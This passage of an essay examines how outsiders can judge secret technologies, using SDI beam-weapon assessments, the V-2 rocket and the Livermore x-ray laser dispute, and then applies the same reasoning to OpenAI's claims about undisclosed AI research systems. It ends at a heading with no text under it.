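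Early in the year, panel members told Cohen that the changes so far were minor and mostly technical, and Patel said they had settled every problem to their satisfaction. But SDIO's agreement did not bind the other offices that still had to read the text. The version that came back on 21 March lacked passages that the panel and the review committee considered crucial to the report's integrity. The panel and the committee refused it. They had some leverage because Marquet had already told a meeting of physicists to expect the report, and some of SDIO's own staff were pushing the other offices to finish.

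The directed-energy office of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) gave the report final clearance in April, and in May it issued an SDIO critique of about 50 pages. Clearance meant only that the text contained no secrets, so officials could properly dispute it. But SDIO had been able to study the panel's argument since September, while independent physicists could not read it until the end of April.

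### How a laser's power changed in review

Besides deleting passages, reviewers introduced the wrong figure for chemical-laser power that the panel's critics later exposed. According to Physics Today, an early draft gave the correct figure, but SDIO altered it during the classification review. Aviation Week then printed the correct figure, so it was no longer secret, and SDIO let the panel restore it. The panel corrected its third chapter but forgot to change the first of its main conclusions.

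The published gap was a factor of 100 from 200 kilowatts, and the correct gap was a factor of 20 from one megawatt. Both imply a requirement of 20 megawatts, so the review had changed only the figure for the power researchers had achieved. "More than 200 kilowatts" was still literally true of a one-megawatt laser, but the stated gap was five times too large.

The published report therefore contradicted itself, and the wrong number was in the part most people would read. Supporters of SDI then attacked the panel for an error that SDIO's review had introduced. The panel was partly to blame, since it had permission to correct the figure but missed one place. The rush to print after 10 April probably contributed.

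SDIO's motive for changing the number was more likely ordinary secrecy than a wish to flatter the programme, because the lower figure made its lasers look worse. Blacking the number out would at least have shown readers that something was missing. By changing it, the reviewers put a misleading statement into a report that carried the physicists' names.

### Carter and the accusation of leaking

Carter's 1984 paper had a much shorter review, which caused a different kind of problem. The fullest account is by Warner, the Heritage Foundation's hostile critic of OTA, so his details need some caution.

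Carter and Peter Sharfman, who managed OTA's security programme, both held high clearances. Carter's let him attend briefings on the design of particular nuclear weapons. In March 1984 they gave a draft to a senior official in the Army's missile-defence office and asked whether it was accurate and whether anything in it was sensitive. The official passed it to his security manager, and on 10 April he handed it back, warning that it contained sensitive material that fell under the Department of Energy and SDIO.

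Warner reported that Sharfman never asked either body or the Army for formal clearance. Senator Pressler released the paper two weeks after the second meeting. Warner did not establish whether Carter had changed the sensitive passages in the meantime, which matters a great deal to the charge against him.

A Livermore scientist then complained to Senator Ted Stevens that the paper revealed ideas that had never appeared in the open literature and that Carter's hosts had protected or classified. A Pentagon inquiry found that nobody in the department was "deliberately culpable". Senator James McClure asked the FBI to investigate OTA, but the bureau said it would need a request from OTA's board or one of the agencies concerned. Senator Orrin Hatch took the matter to the Senate Ethics Committee, which was still considering it when Warner wrote in November.

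The Defense Department was reportedly reluctant to make the request that the FBI needed. To prove its case, it would have had to say in public which passages were secret and admit that its own offices had handled the draft carelessly. The charge was therefore hard to prove, but also hard to refute, because Carter could not discuss the disputed passages without drawing attention to them. His access exposed him to this charge. An analyst who has never held a clearance may guess a secret correctly, but nobody can accuse him of repeating a classified briefing.

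Carter said he could give "a fully adequate picture" without classified material. He wrote that the important features of beam weapons rested on well-known physics, and that there was no point at such an early stage in discussing them in enough detail for secrets to matter. That is good reason to think his argument didn't need secrets, but it cannot show that he didn't inadvertently include any.

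The complaint about bias was easier for outsiders to judge. Critics said that OTA should not have hired somebody unsympathetic to missile defence. OTA's own advisory council also told the director, John Gibbons, that it was dissatisfied with the paper and that he should publish no more like it.

On 4 June, William Taft, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, made the Pentagon's request to withdraw the paper. The request relied on technical critiques by SDI's study team, scientists at Los Alamos and three prominent physicists. Gibbons consulted three outside reviewers: Charles Townes; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research. He followed their advice and kept the paper. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1985) still lists it among the year's publications.

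These reviewers were well qualified and had the Pentagon's objections, but they could have been more independent. Carter had thanked Kent by name for helping with his research, and Perry became chairman of OTA's advisory council within the year. According to Warner, the reviewers also gave their answers by telephone. Written reviews, published alongside the Pentagon's critiques, would have let readers judge the technical dispute for themselves.

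### The missing chapters of the 1988 study

Congress tried to avoid a repeat of this when it ordered OTA's second study of SDI. It required by law a classified report "together with an unclassified version", and told OTA to examine whether a defence was feasible, whether it could survive an attack on itself and whether its software could be written. OTA delivered the classified report at the end of August 1987. The public version, Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), came out the following May.

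OTA's staff complained in the preface that the wheels of bureaucracy had turned "very slowly—when they turned at all". Little happened until SDIO intervened at the end of November. Over the next four months, its staff helped OTA revise the whole report into a version that both considered unclassified. The Defense Department accepted nine of the twelve chapters and withheld the last three.

Chapter 10 covered ways of getting missiles past a defence, such as decoys and electronic jamming. The other two withheld chapters covered attacks on the defence's own satellites, including what might happen if both superpowers had similar systems in orbit. OTA summarised the three chapters' main conclusions at the front of the volume and printed their headings at the end, each with a notice that the department was still withholding the text.

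Comparing two of the study's findings shows the effect most clearly. OTA saw a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle, and defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. SDIO replied that the military had deployed other systems, such as the Aegis defence for ships, without testing them completely. Readers can follow this dispute in detail because OTA published two chapters and a long appendix on computing. OTA reports there, for example, that sea trials of Aegis against 20 target missiles exposed several software errors, which cost about $450,000 to fix.

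OTA also found that Soviet nuclear weapons fired up at the satellites could severely weaken the first two phases of the defence. SDIO said protective measures could counter this threat. The public has much less evidence on this point, because the first chapter only summarises the issue and the supporting analysis was in the withheld chapters. An expert may be able to judge the threat from general knowledge, but other readers cannot fully check how OTA reached its view.

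OTA argued that the missing chapters were too general to help an adversary, and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate". SDIO, which knew the system better than anyone else in the Pentagon, had agreed that the chapters contained no secrets. That makes the department's decision hard to defend on security grounds alone, though the department could have answered that even a general discussion would show an enemy which weaknesses worried American analysts most.

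Delay also gave the Pentagon an argument against the findings. In April 1988, before the report was released, the Washington Post published a summary of it. The Pentagon responded that some of the most damaging criticisms rested on old information, according to an indignant Los Angeles Times editorial, *Catastrophic Failure*. The information was old partly because the Pentagon had delayed the report. OTA's dates show that the Pentagon held it for less than eight months, though the editorial said nearly a year. OTA considered the public version reasonably up to date because SDIO had supplied new information during the revision.

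### Whether access makes a verdict more reliable

Whether seeing secret evidence makes an assessor more likely to be right depends, among other things, on whether the secrets bear on the question. Carter's main calculations used optics, orbits and public facts about missiles, so a physicist with no clearance could have done most of them. Access mattered more for the power of the best chemical laser, where anyone who relied on the lower figure was wrong by a factor of five. Access tends to become more useful as a technology matures and the details of an actual design start to matter.

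Even when classified information doesn't change an assessor's calculations, access to it can rule out the common reply that outside critics would think differently if they knew what the government knows. Carter had seen the classified studies and could say that the schemes were still only on paper, which nobody outside the Pentagon can say about Golden Dome.

The argument also assumes that the owner shows the assessor a fair selection of accurate material. Briefers choose what to present, and even honest ones run out of time. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, the New York Times in 1993 quoted four unnamed former officials as saying that SDI staff had rigged a 1984 test and faked other data. The deception was reportedly aimed at the Soviet Union but also misled Congress. The word of unnamed sources does not prove this happened,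 but if it did, a cleared assessor would probably have read the same false results. Physical limits and independent measurements protect an assessor better than a clearance does, because an owner cannot fake them as easily.

Assessors who depend on an owner may also hesitate to criticise it, though the record is fairly encouraging. DeLauer hoped that the physicists' study would serve the president's aims, but the panel reported gaps of several powers of ten. SDIO's staff spent months helping OTA, which still criticised how little SDIO was spending on software research. These cases show that access does not guarantee a favourable verdict. They are much weaker evidence on whether assessors make smaller concessions, such as softening a sentence or leaving out a question to keep the next briefing friendly, because those would leave no trace.

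Finally, the reader must be able to see why the assessor reached the verdict. This premise fails most often, and it failed for OTA's findings on satellites. Access may well have made OTA's analysts more likely to be right about satellites, but readers outside the government had only a summary of that work, though they could examine the reasoning on software in detail.

### Terms that protect the assessor

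Before the first briefing, both sides should agree in writing on who will review the text, how long they may take and who settles disagreements. They should also agree that reviewers may remove secrets but may not change opinions. The physicists accepted a review in return for access, but then had to wait while one office after another read the report. Carter's informal review had the opposite weakness, because nobody with the authority to clear the paper ever did so. After that dispute, OTA and the Pentagon began to draft a standard procedure. That procedure evidently did not prevent the long argument of 1987 and 1988, nor did the law that required a public version.

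The agreement should also cover the scope of the study. Supporters of SDI complained in The Scientist that the physicists had interpreted their subject too broadly. The panel had a written charter, so readers could compare the report with what the society had asked for.

An assessor should make deletions visible. Readers could see from OTA's printed headings which subjects were missing and that the Defense Department was responsible. An assessor can likewise leave a marked blank for a single missing number, and should refuse to print a wrong number in its place. If published sources or a fresh calculation can support the same point, as they often did for the physicists, the assessor may not need the secret.

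An independent review committee can help an assessor resist pressure from officials. Pake's committee saw the draft before the government did, so its members knew what the officials had cut and could support the panel in refusing those cuts. But the committee had less than two weeks for its final check and missed the error in the first conclusion. After any review, somebody needs to compare the cleared text with the original and trace every altered figure through the summary, tables and conclusions.

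As a safeguard, Warner wanted OTA to print an agency's comments as an appendix whenever a study relied on that agency's information, as Congress's auditors already did. This is a good idea, because officials can then answer criticism in public instead of trying to remove it in private. He also wanted each study's advisory panel to be able to veto a report it considered biased or inaccurate. That would have been a mistake, because officials and contractors often sit on such panels and could have used the veto to block findings that contained no secrets.

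## What can be concluded without access

Many assessors never get as far as negotiating terms. The owner tells them nothing, or they decline a briefing because it would limit what they could publish. If they reach a verdict anyway, officials can reply that they would think differently if they had seen the secret evidence. This argument from secret knowledge has three premises and a conclusion:

- Officials hold data that they have not published.
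- Outsiders do not have these data.
- The data would change the outsiders' verdict.
- The outsiders' verdict therefore carries no weight.

Even if outsiders lack important data, it does not follow that their verdicts should be dismissed. Missing data are a reason to hold a verdict less firmly, but the verdict may still be the best estimate anyone can make from public evidence. An official who dismisses critics for lacking data also cannot consistently quote outside supporters who lack the same data.

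### Testing the premises

At the concept stage, officials may have no decisive data to hide, because nobody has measured a system that does not yet exist. Outsiders can also sometimes work out what matters in a document they do not have. Carter, for example, calculated an upper limit for the x-ray laser without using its classified wavelength.

The claim that undisclosed data would change the verdict is the hardest to check, because only officials have seen the data. But an assessor can test how much a hidden number could matter by repeating the calculation with its most favourable plausible value.

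Carter's figures for the neutral particle beam are an example. The weapon would accelerate charged atoms and then strip off their extra electrons, because the Earth's magnetic field would bend a charged beam. The stripping knocks the atoms slightly sideways, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum for how far they spread. In Carter's example, an orbiting accelerator with a 50-megawatt beam would deliver 400 watts per square centimetre to a missile 2,000 kilometres away. Even very thin air breaks up such a beam, so it could not reach a missile below about 160 kilometres. A missile like the American MX burns out at 200 kilometres, which leaves about 10 seconds to attack it before then.

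Nobody knew how much of this radiation a missile could survive. The table compares two possibilities, assuming the missiles are in one region and about 100 accelerators must be in orbit to keep one within range of them.

| What destroys the missile | Energy needed per square centimetre | Time per missile | Missiles one accelerator can destroy | Accelerators in orbit per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
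| Damage to its structure | 2,000 joules | 5 seconds | 2 | 50 |
| Disruption of its electronics | 20 joules | 0.05 seconds | 200 | 0.5 |

A secret test of missile electronics could therefore improve the estimated exchange ratio a hundredfold. Carter called the worse ratio preposterous and thought even the better one scarcely promising. But no test result could help against a missile that burns out at 80 or 90 kilometres, because the beam could not reach it. So if an official said that secret data would change the verdict, that could be true of the cost of stopping slow-burning missiles but not of fast-burning ones.

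### Carter's reply and its limits

Carter answered the argument by saying that the important physics was public and that there was "little basis for" discussing secret details so early. Because he had full access to the classified studies, he could also vouch that they did not change the assessment. An assessor without access can repeat his calculations but cannot vouch for this.

Carter had to assume a value for the X-ray wavelength in his paper because the real one was classified. He chose a round figure of one nanometre. X-rays of that wavelength could not reach a missile below about 100 kilometres, but much shorter ones might reach down to about 60. A fast-burning missile would burn out at 80 or 90 kilometres (Carter used 80 as a working figure), so whether it would be safe depended partly on the classified wavelength. His reply holds for the main features of beam weapons, but not for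 every comparison between a weapon and a countermeasure.

### The V-2 rocket

British officials argued from early 1943 until the autumn of 1944 about whether Germany had a long-range rocket and how powerful it was. Although they had access to British secrets, they were all outsiders to the German programme. The most prominent doubter was Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), Winston Churchill's scientific adviser.

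Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, gives the popular version of his argument. A long-range rocket would need enormous thrust, which only a huge charge of solid fuel could supply, and such a rocket would need a conspicuous launcher. Nobody had found a launcher, so the rocket did not exist. If this account is correct, his mistake was to assume that the rocket had to use solid fuel. The actual weapon burned alcohol with liquid oxygen (Perring, 2019, *The German V2 Rocket Bomb*).

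The choice of fuel matters because of the basic equation of rocketry:

final speed = exhaust speed × natural logarithm of (full weight ÷ empty weight)

This leaves out air resistance and the pull of gravity while the engine runs. Solid fuel burns inside its container, so the whole container has to withstand the pressure. A liquid-fuelled rocket can pump its fuel from light tanks into a small combustion chamber. The V-2 weighed about 12.5 tonnes full and 3.8 tonnes empty, a ratio of 3.3, whose logarithm is 1.2. If a hypothetical solid-fuel rocket had a steel case so heavy that fuel made up only a third of its total weight, its ratio would be 1.5 and the logarithm 0.4. With the same exhaust speed, it would reach a third of the V-2's speed and fly about a ninth as far.

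But Cherwell may not have made this mistake. In *Lost In Space*, the RAF officer Bryan Hunt writes that Cherwell doubted that a single-stage liquid-fuelled rocket could fly 150 to 200 miles, and assumed that the Germans would fire it from a "projector", a kind of giant launching tube. The two accounts differ on the fuel, but in both he expected a large launcher. In fact, German crews moved V-2s in mobile convoys and launched them from any piece of open ground.

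Intelligence analysts were right that the German long-range rocket existed but badly wrong about its size. A report of June 1943, reproduced in The National Archives' *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943), combined evidence from agents, prisoners and photographs. It concluded that the Germans were developing a rocket and had not planted the evidence. It estimated that the rocket was 38 feet long and 6 to 7 feet wide and weighed 40 to 80 tons.

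From those numbers alone, a reader could have inferred that the analysts seem to have assumed solid fuel. A cylinder of that size holds about 36 cubic metres, so the estimate implies a density of 1.1 to 2.2 tons per cubic metre. That is denser than water and about what one would expect from a steel case packed with solid fuel. Weapons and Warfare also reports that all sides assumed solid fuel at first.

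Three days later, at a meeting in the Cabinet War Room, Cherwell called a rocket of up to 80 tons absurd and said the Germans had mocked it up to frighten the British, according to another article on Weapons and Warfare. He was right to doubt the weight, which was at least three times too high. But he concluded that the Germans had no rocket at all, when he had shown only that one imagined rocket was implausible. Photographs are better evidence of whether an object exists than calculations about a design its owner may not have used.

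Both errors had harmful consequences. Hunt reports that Allied bombers attacked supposed rocket-launching sites for months with almost no effect on the V-2's eventual deployment. Estimates that the warhead weighed ten tons, when it actually weighed about one, led the Home Secretary to fear more than 100,000 deaths a month.

Carter's reply would not have helped Cherwell, because the V-2 was past the concept stage. It had flown successfully on 3 October 1942, so the Germans had already settled details such as the fuel and launcher.

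### The Soviet site at Semipalatinsk

In 1977 General George Keegan, who had recently retired as head of US Air Force intelligence, believed that Soviet engineers were developing a particle-beam weapon at a secret research site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Aviation Week publicised the claim in May, but other American officials disagreed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans learned that engineers had used the site to test nuclear rocket engines.

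Carter's account of the physics, written seven years after the alarm, suggests that an outsider could have doubted that the supposed weapon would work. The Earth's magnetic field bends a charged beam, and air breaks up a neutral one, so a beam fired from the ground would struggle to reach a missile in space. The one theoretical exception was an electron beam that follows a channel bored by a laser, but this could work only in the extremely thin air of near-Earth space.

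Physics could not have shown what the buildings were for, because a beam weapon and a nuclear engine might both require isolation, heavy shielding and a large power supply. To choose between them, an analyst needs evidence that only one would produce, such as a particular exhaust gas.

Keegan had access to American secrets because he had run an intelligence service, but he and his critics were all looking at a Soviet site from outside. Other officials who cite secret intelligence may also have only photographs and guesses, and the public cannot tell how much of the conclusion comes from observation.

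### The x-ray laser at Livermore

The people who quarreled over the x-ray laser had the American test results. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons research at the Livermore laboratory until he resigned that post in October 1985, accused two colleagues of giving senior officials "overly optimistic and technically incorrect" accounts of the laser. The colleagues were Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, and Lowell Wood, who later attacked the physicists' study of beam weapons.

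Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the dispute in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). It compared what Teller and Wood had told officials with what the laboratory's managers had said, but did not try to decide which statements were true.

Part of the quarrel was about the word "quantitative." In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions. He also thought the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a letter in which he changed "quantitative" to "qualitative" and said many physics questions remained. But in a memorandum three weeks later, he claimed excellent quantitative agreement for two of the three measurements. GAO found no agreed numerical threshold for calling a result quantitative rather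 than qualitative.

A year later Teller made a much larger claim in a letter to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, about a brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He suggested that a single module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile if they all came into its view. Nobody had carried out a nuclear test of this concept. Woodruff drafted a reply calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, told a congressional hearing in 1986 that no data supported the claim, and later told the auditors that no data refuted it either.

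An outsider can use Carter's public calculation to examine Teller's claim. At 10,000 kilometres, Carter's perfect one-megaton laser would deliver about 15 times the energy needed to destroy one booster, so it could destroy about 15 if its rods were aimed at separate targets. To destroy all 1,400 Soviet missiles from that distance, it would have to be about 90 times brighter. At 1,000 kilometres it would have enough energy without being any brighter, but no single point is that close to all the Soviet missile fields.

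This calculation does not prove Teller wrong. He said theoretical calculations pointed to a way of directing the beams more precisely, which could avoid a limit Carter had assumed. GAO dates the Super-Excalibur concept to early or mid-1984, and Carter's information was current to the start of that year. So a secret idea did bear on Carter's calculation, but no secret test had shown that the idea worked. An outsider could fairly have said that a desk-sized weapon would need a far brighter beam than the best one known to physics, and asked whether anybody had produced one.

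Access also exposed officials to bad data, and for a time they were more likely to be misled by it than outsiders who had never seen it. In April 1985 Wood briefed CIA director William Casey using test results that the laboratory later found were incorrect. Before the laboratory reached that conclusion, GAO (1986) had reported that Livermore's own analysis raised questions about the accuracy of some measurements and led to changes in the equipment.

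Even people with access did not always hear both sides. Batzel preferred that Woodruff not send his correcting letters, so Woodruff didn't send them. Woodruff gave his views to Keyworth and Nitze in person, but told the auditors that he had no such opportunity with Casey or with Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. After the auditors reported, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists against disagreeing in public (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*). Outsiders who hear no dissent from a secret laboratory therefore have little reason to assume that its scientists agree.

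GAO's auditors interviewed selected Livermore scientists and found no general agreement on the disputed statements. A local-history website, FoundSF's *UC Berkeley*, claims that five of the eight scientists interviewed later said the auditors had misrepresented them. In 1989 GAO refused to retract its report. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), it maintained that it had recorded the interviews accurately but said some of the scientists might since have changed their minds. The interviews are better evidence that insiders disagreed than of who was right.

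### How much evidence each verdict needs

Assessors can avoid some of these disputes by choosing a verdict that their evidence supports. The table ranks five verdicts by how much evidence each requires, from least to most.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | A specific question that present knowledge cannot answer, and ideally an experiment that could | An electron beam following a channel through thin air |
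| Feasible in principle | Known physics that permits the effect, preferably with a laboratory demonstration | A nuclear explosion powering an x-ray laser |
| Remote for a stated goal | A measurable goal, a large shortfall, and reasons to think that improvements or countermeasures will not favour the system | Near-perfect defence of American cities |
| Physically impossible | A physical limit that applies to every version of the concept | A neutral particle beam destroying a missile deep in the atmosphere |
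| Working | Realistic tests of a complete system against its goal | A V-2 carrying a warhead to London |

A conclusion of "undecided" needs the least evidence, but it should still be specific. Carter explained that the physics of the electron beam was so complex that only experiments could show whether the idea was feasible even in principle. This is more useful than saying only that the future is uncertain, because readers know to look for experimental results.

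A technology can be feasible in principle but still far from meeting a stated goal. Teller considered the basic scientific question answered once a test had produced x-ray laser light, and he called the remaining work engineering. Woodruff replied that the laboratory needed more experiments before it could even assess whether a weapon was feasible.

A claim that a technology is physically impossible is hard to establish because a single overlooked version could disprove it. Even if no solid-fuel rocket could fly 200 miles, for example, a liquid-fuel rocket might. The assessor has to show that the physical limit applies to every version of the technology, or narrow the claim to the versions it does apply to.

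At the concept stage, neither insiders nor outsiders can conclude that a technology works, because nobody can test a complete system. Outsiders may be able to conclude this later if they can observe the system or its effects. Londoners, for example, could observe the explosions of German weapons without seeing any German documents.

### Why failure is easier to show than success

An assessor can show that a defence does not work by finding one necessary requirement that it fails, but to show that it works, someone must show that it meets all its requirements together.

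If a hypothetical system had ten independent requirements and a 90 percent chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting all ten would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Confirming that it met nine would still leave a 10 percent chance of failure, while conclusive evidence that it failed any one would be enough to reject the design.

Outsiders can also identify problems with a concept more easily than they can confirm that it works, because physical requirements are often public. They can calculate how much energy a laser must deliver without inspecting it, but to establish that it delivers that energy reliably, they need test results, which usually belong to the owner.

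A performance gap shows only that *known* methods do not meet the requirement. A secret laboratory may have found a better method, or someone may later invent one that nobody has yet described.

Carter wrote that no proof about future technology was available. To prove that no future technology could protect American cities, he would have had to examine inventions that did not exist. A physical law can rule out a whole class of devices, but designers with a goal as broad as protecting cities are not limited to one class. Carter compared the problem to politics, where nobody could prove that the United States and the Soviet Union would not settle their differences within a few decades and stop aiming missiles at each other, yet neither government could base its plans on that possibility.

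The lack of proof does not put optimists and sceptics on equal terms. Carter's verdict that near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to plan on was a judgement, but outsiders can still assess the reasons for it. Sponsors can ask for money to research a remote possibility, but the absence of disproof is not evidence that a defence will protect anyone.

### Conditional verdicts

When hidden facts matter, an assessor can give a conditional verdict for each possibility, stating what would follow if the system had certain features. This lets outsiders finish their reasoning without pretending to know the design.

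Carter did this for x-ray lasers that the United States would keep on the ground and launch into space on warning of an attack. He did not need their secret wavelength to see that each laser would have to climb above the Earth's horizon before the Soviet missile burned out. The result depended on where the lasers started:

- If they started in the United States, each would need a booster many thousands of times larger than the Saturn V that carried astronauts to the Moon.
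- If they started in Britain, each would still need an enormous booster and would be in position only seconds before an MX-like missile burned out.
- If they started from submarines just off the Soviet coast, instant warning might give them a few seconds against an MX-like missile, or almost a minute against the slower SS-18.

Even if officials kept the basing plan secret, the public could still assess the options. Launching from American soil would be hopeless, and launching from submarines would depend on nearly instant decisions and slow-burning missiles. Submarines would still be the least bad option, and readers could rule them out if officials denied planning to use them.

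A conditional verdict can mislead, however, if the condition is wrong. In August 1943, Duncan Sandys, the minister who led the British inquiry into German rockets, wrote that a range of 200 miles was "by no means impossible" if the Germans had a new fuel with a very high energy content (Sandys, 1943, *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*). This was more useful than declaring the rocket real or absurd, because it gave intelligence officers something to look for. But the V-2 reached that range by burning a mixture of alcohol and water with liquid oxygen, so an analyst who searched only for an exotic fuel could have missed it.

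Sandys could have stated the condition as a required speed instead of a mechanism. If we ignore air resistance and the height at which the engine stops, a projectile needs about 1.8 kilometres per second to fly 200 miles. The V-2 flew that far at about 1.6 because its engine stopped high above the ground. The statement "If the rocket can reach about this speed, London is within range" would have applied to any fuel.

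Insiders also give conditional verdicts. In his unsent letter to Nitze, Woodruff wrote that Livermore could not achieve the brightness planned for the original x-ray laser, Excalibur, before the end of the century at its current funding. He thought it could do so in the foreseeable future with about $150 million more a year for several years, and that a full weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. GAO replaced his exact dates with general phrases and marked each change with brackets, so readers could follow the condition without learning the dates.

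A conditional verdict can become evasive if the assessor never says which condition is likely. Woodruff avoided this by adding that the weapon Teller described was very unlikely. Assessors should give any evidence they have about a condition or, if they have none, say what observation would help.

### What a refusal to disclose should do to belief

Owners often refuse to say which condition holds. Critics may take the refusal as a sign of failure, and supporters as a sign that the owners have something valuable to protect. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows when either reading is justified.

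The numbers in this example are invented. An assessor is considering 100 secret programmes and expects 20 to work. Owners refuse to disclose their results in half of the working programmes and in 90 percent of the failing ones.

1. Among the 20 working programmes, 10 owners refuse.
2. Among the 80 failing programmes, 72 owners refuse.
3. That makes 82 refusals, of which 10 come from working programmes.
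4. After a refusal, the chance that a programme works is 10 ÷ 82, or about 12 percent.

The refusal lowered the assessor's belief from 20 percent to 12 percent. The table keeps the starting belief at 20 percent and varies how often each kind of owner refuses.

| Owners of working systems who refuse | Owners of failing systems who refuse | Belief that the system works after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
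| 10% | 90% | 3% |
| 50% | 90% | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% | 28% |

The first three rows differ only in how often owners of working systems refuse. A refusal is strong evidence of failure if these owners rarely refuse, but no evidence if they refuse as often as owners of failing systems. The last row shows that a refusal can even raise the assessor's belief that the system works, if owners of failing systems are more willing to talk. They might be, for example, if they need publicity to win funds.

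Nobody knows how often the owners of working and non-working technologies refuse outsiders access, because some secret programmes fail without the public hearing of them. But owners of working weapons have reasons to stay silent. Germany developed the V-2 in great secrecy, and it worked. Even the British government, whose country was under attack, blamed the first explosions on gas leaks and, according to Hunt, kept up the story for several weeks for security reasons. For most military secrets, both rates of refusal are probably high, so a refusal should change an assessor's mind very little.

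Agreement to disclose can be much more informative than refusal. At the rates in the worked example, owners would disclose the results of 10 working programmes and 8 failing ones. Learning that an owner was willing to disclose would therefore raise the assessor's belief that the programme works from 20 percent to 56 percent, before the assessor had read any of the results.

The significance of a refusal to share details also depends on who is asking. If owners of working systems would usually brief Congress's own analysts in a secure room, refusing to brief them should be stronger evidence that a system doesn't work than refusing to tell the public. The refusal might still have an innocent explanation, such as a design that keeps changing.

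Assessors can easily give repeated refusals too much weight. If the assessor in the worked example treated three refusals as independent evidence, belief would fall to about 4 percent. But an office with a blanket rule against disclosure will refuse every request whether its system works or not, so three refusals are little more informative than one. A change in behaviour deserves more attention. If an office has regularly published its test results and stops after a particular test, a bad result becomes a more likely explanation, though the office may also have started testing something it has more reason to hide.

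## Judging undisclosed AI capabilities from outside the laboratory

AI developers also decide how much outsiders may know about their work. Outsiders can assess an undisclosed model partly as they would a secret weapon, by breaking vague goals into parts and using physical evidence to work out limits. But unlike Reagan's missile shield, which was never finished, the model may already be complete, and physics is much less useful for predicting what it can do.

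### What developers keep hidden

In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a mathematical proof by an internal model. It called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its leading public model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). People outside the company could read the proof but could not use the model. Outsiders commonly learn what new models can do after a delay. After an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a remark that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else".

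Developers can also hide how they use a model. A company might sell one version to customers while its own researchers use a better one to write code. Governments may have AI projects they have not announced.

An assessor should first establish whether a claim is about an existing model or a promised one. The model behind the proof was secret but mature, like the SS-18 missile, and OpenAI could have let an outsider test it the same day. OpenAI has also promised an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but that system is still at the concept stage. An outsider with full access to the company could not test it, but might learn how well earlier models do parts of the job.

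The objection that outsiders lack the decisive data is more often true of a finished AI model than of an unbuilt weapon, because the model's developer either has the data or could collect them quickly.

### Splitting OpenAI's research claims

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set deadlines in October 2025 for both the intern and a more capable researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

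The definition gives a type of task and a rough length, but no success rate and no limit on human help. "Can carry out" might mean that the system has succeeded once or that it succeeds nine times in ten. Goal-splitting turns the announcement into several claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system has completed a research task worth several days of human work | One documented case, with the instructions and any human help |
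| It completes such tasks reliably | A success rate on tasks chosen in advance, including the failures |
| It saves researchers time | Human hours with and without it, counting the time spent directing and checking |
| It speeds up research as a whole | More useful results from the same staff and computing |

OpenAI's evidence bears mostly on the second claim. It reported that the success rates of its coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, rose from January to July on tasks of several lengths. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out those the classifier could not determine. If agents succeeded in 60 sessions out of 100, failed in 20 and left 20 uncertain, the reported success rate would be 75 percent, but the true rate could be anything from 60 to 80 percent.

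More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim to have an intern, since the definition allows human direction. But these tasks would take a person a working day at most, less than the few days in the definition. It is also hard to tell how much time the agents saved, because an intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of repairs.

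OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of research would probably not increase as much as its measures of activity, and that its researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power. If coding and experiments take up 80 percent of a project's time and agents make them ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 3.6 times faster, because the other 20 percent takes as long as before. Even if coding and experiments took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

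The most quoted figure in the announcement was that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This measures how long agents run, and as eWeek pointed out, it does not show how many researchers they could replace.

The evidence makes it plausible that OpenAI has a system that sometimes does several days' work under direction. Outsiders cannot tell from this evidence whether it does so reliably. A success rate for tasks of several days, with the human hours each one took, would do much to settle the question.

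OpenAI's goal for 2028 is vaguer. It wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning (the method behind current AI models) and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). A system that suggests a useful experiment would meet a weak reading of this goal, and existing models may already do that. Under a strong reading, the system would have to choose the problems, design the experiments and improve the next model while people only supervised.

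OpenAI reported that high-level planning still made up very little of what its agents wrote, and that people still set its research priorities. This suggests that the strong version is some way off, but the share of text is a poor measure of planning because an important decision can take one sentence. A better test would have judges compare projects chosen by agents with projects chosen by people, without knowing which were which.

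OpenAI says it met its 2026 target on time, but this is weak evidence that it will meet the next one, because OpenAI both defined the target and measured the result. Outsiders could ask it to publish now a measurable standard for 2028, so that it cannot switch to a weaker one later. They should also distinguish the 2028 goal from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without needing people. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach that safely.

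### From a data centre's power to a limit on training

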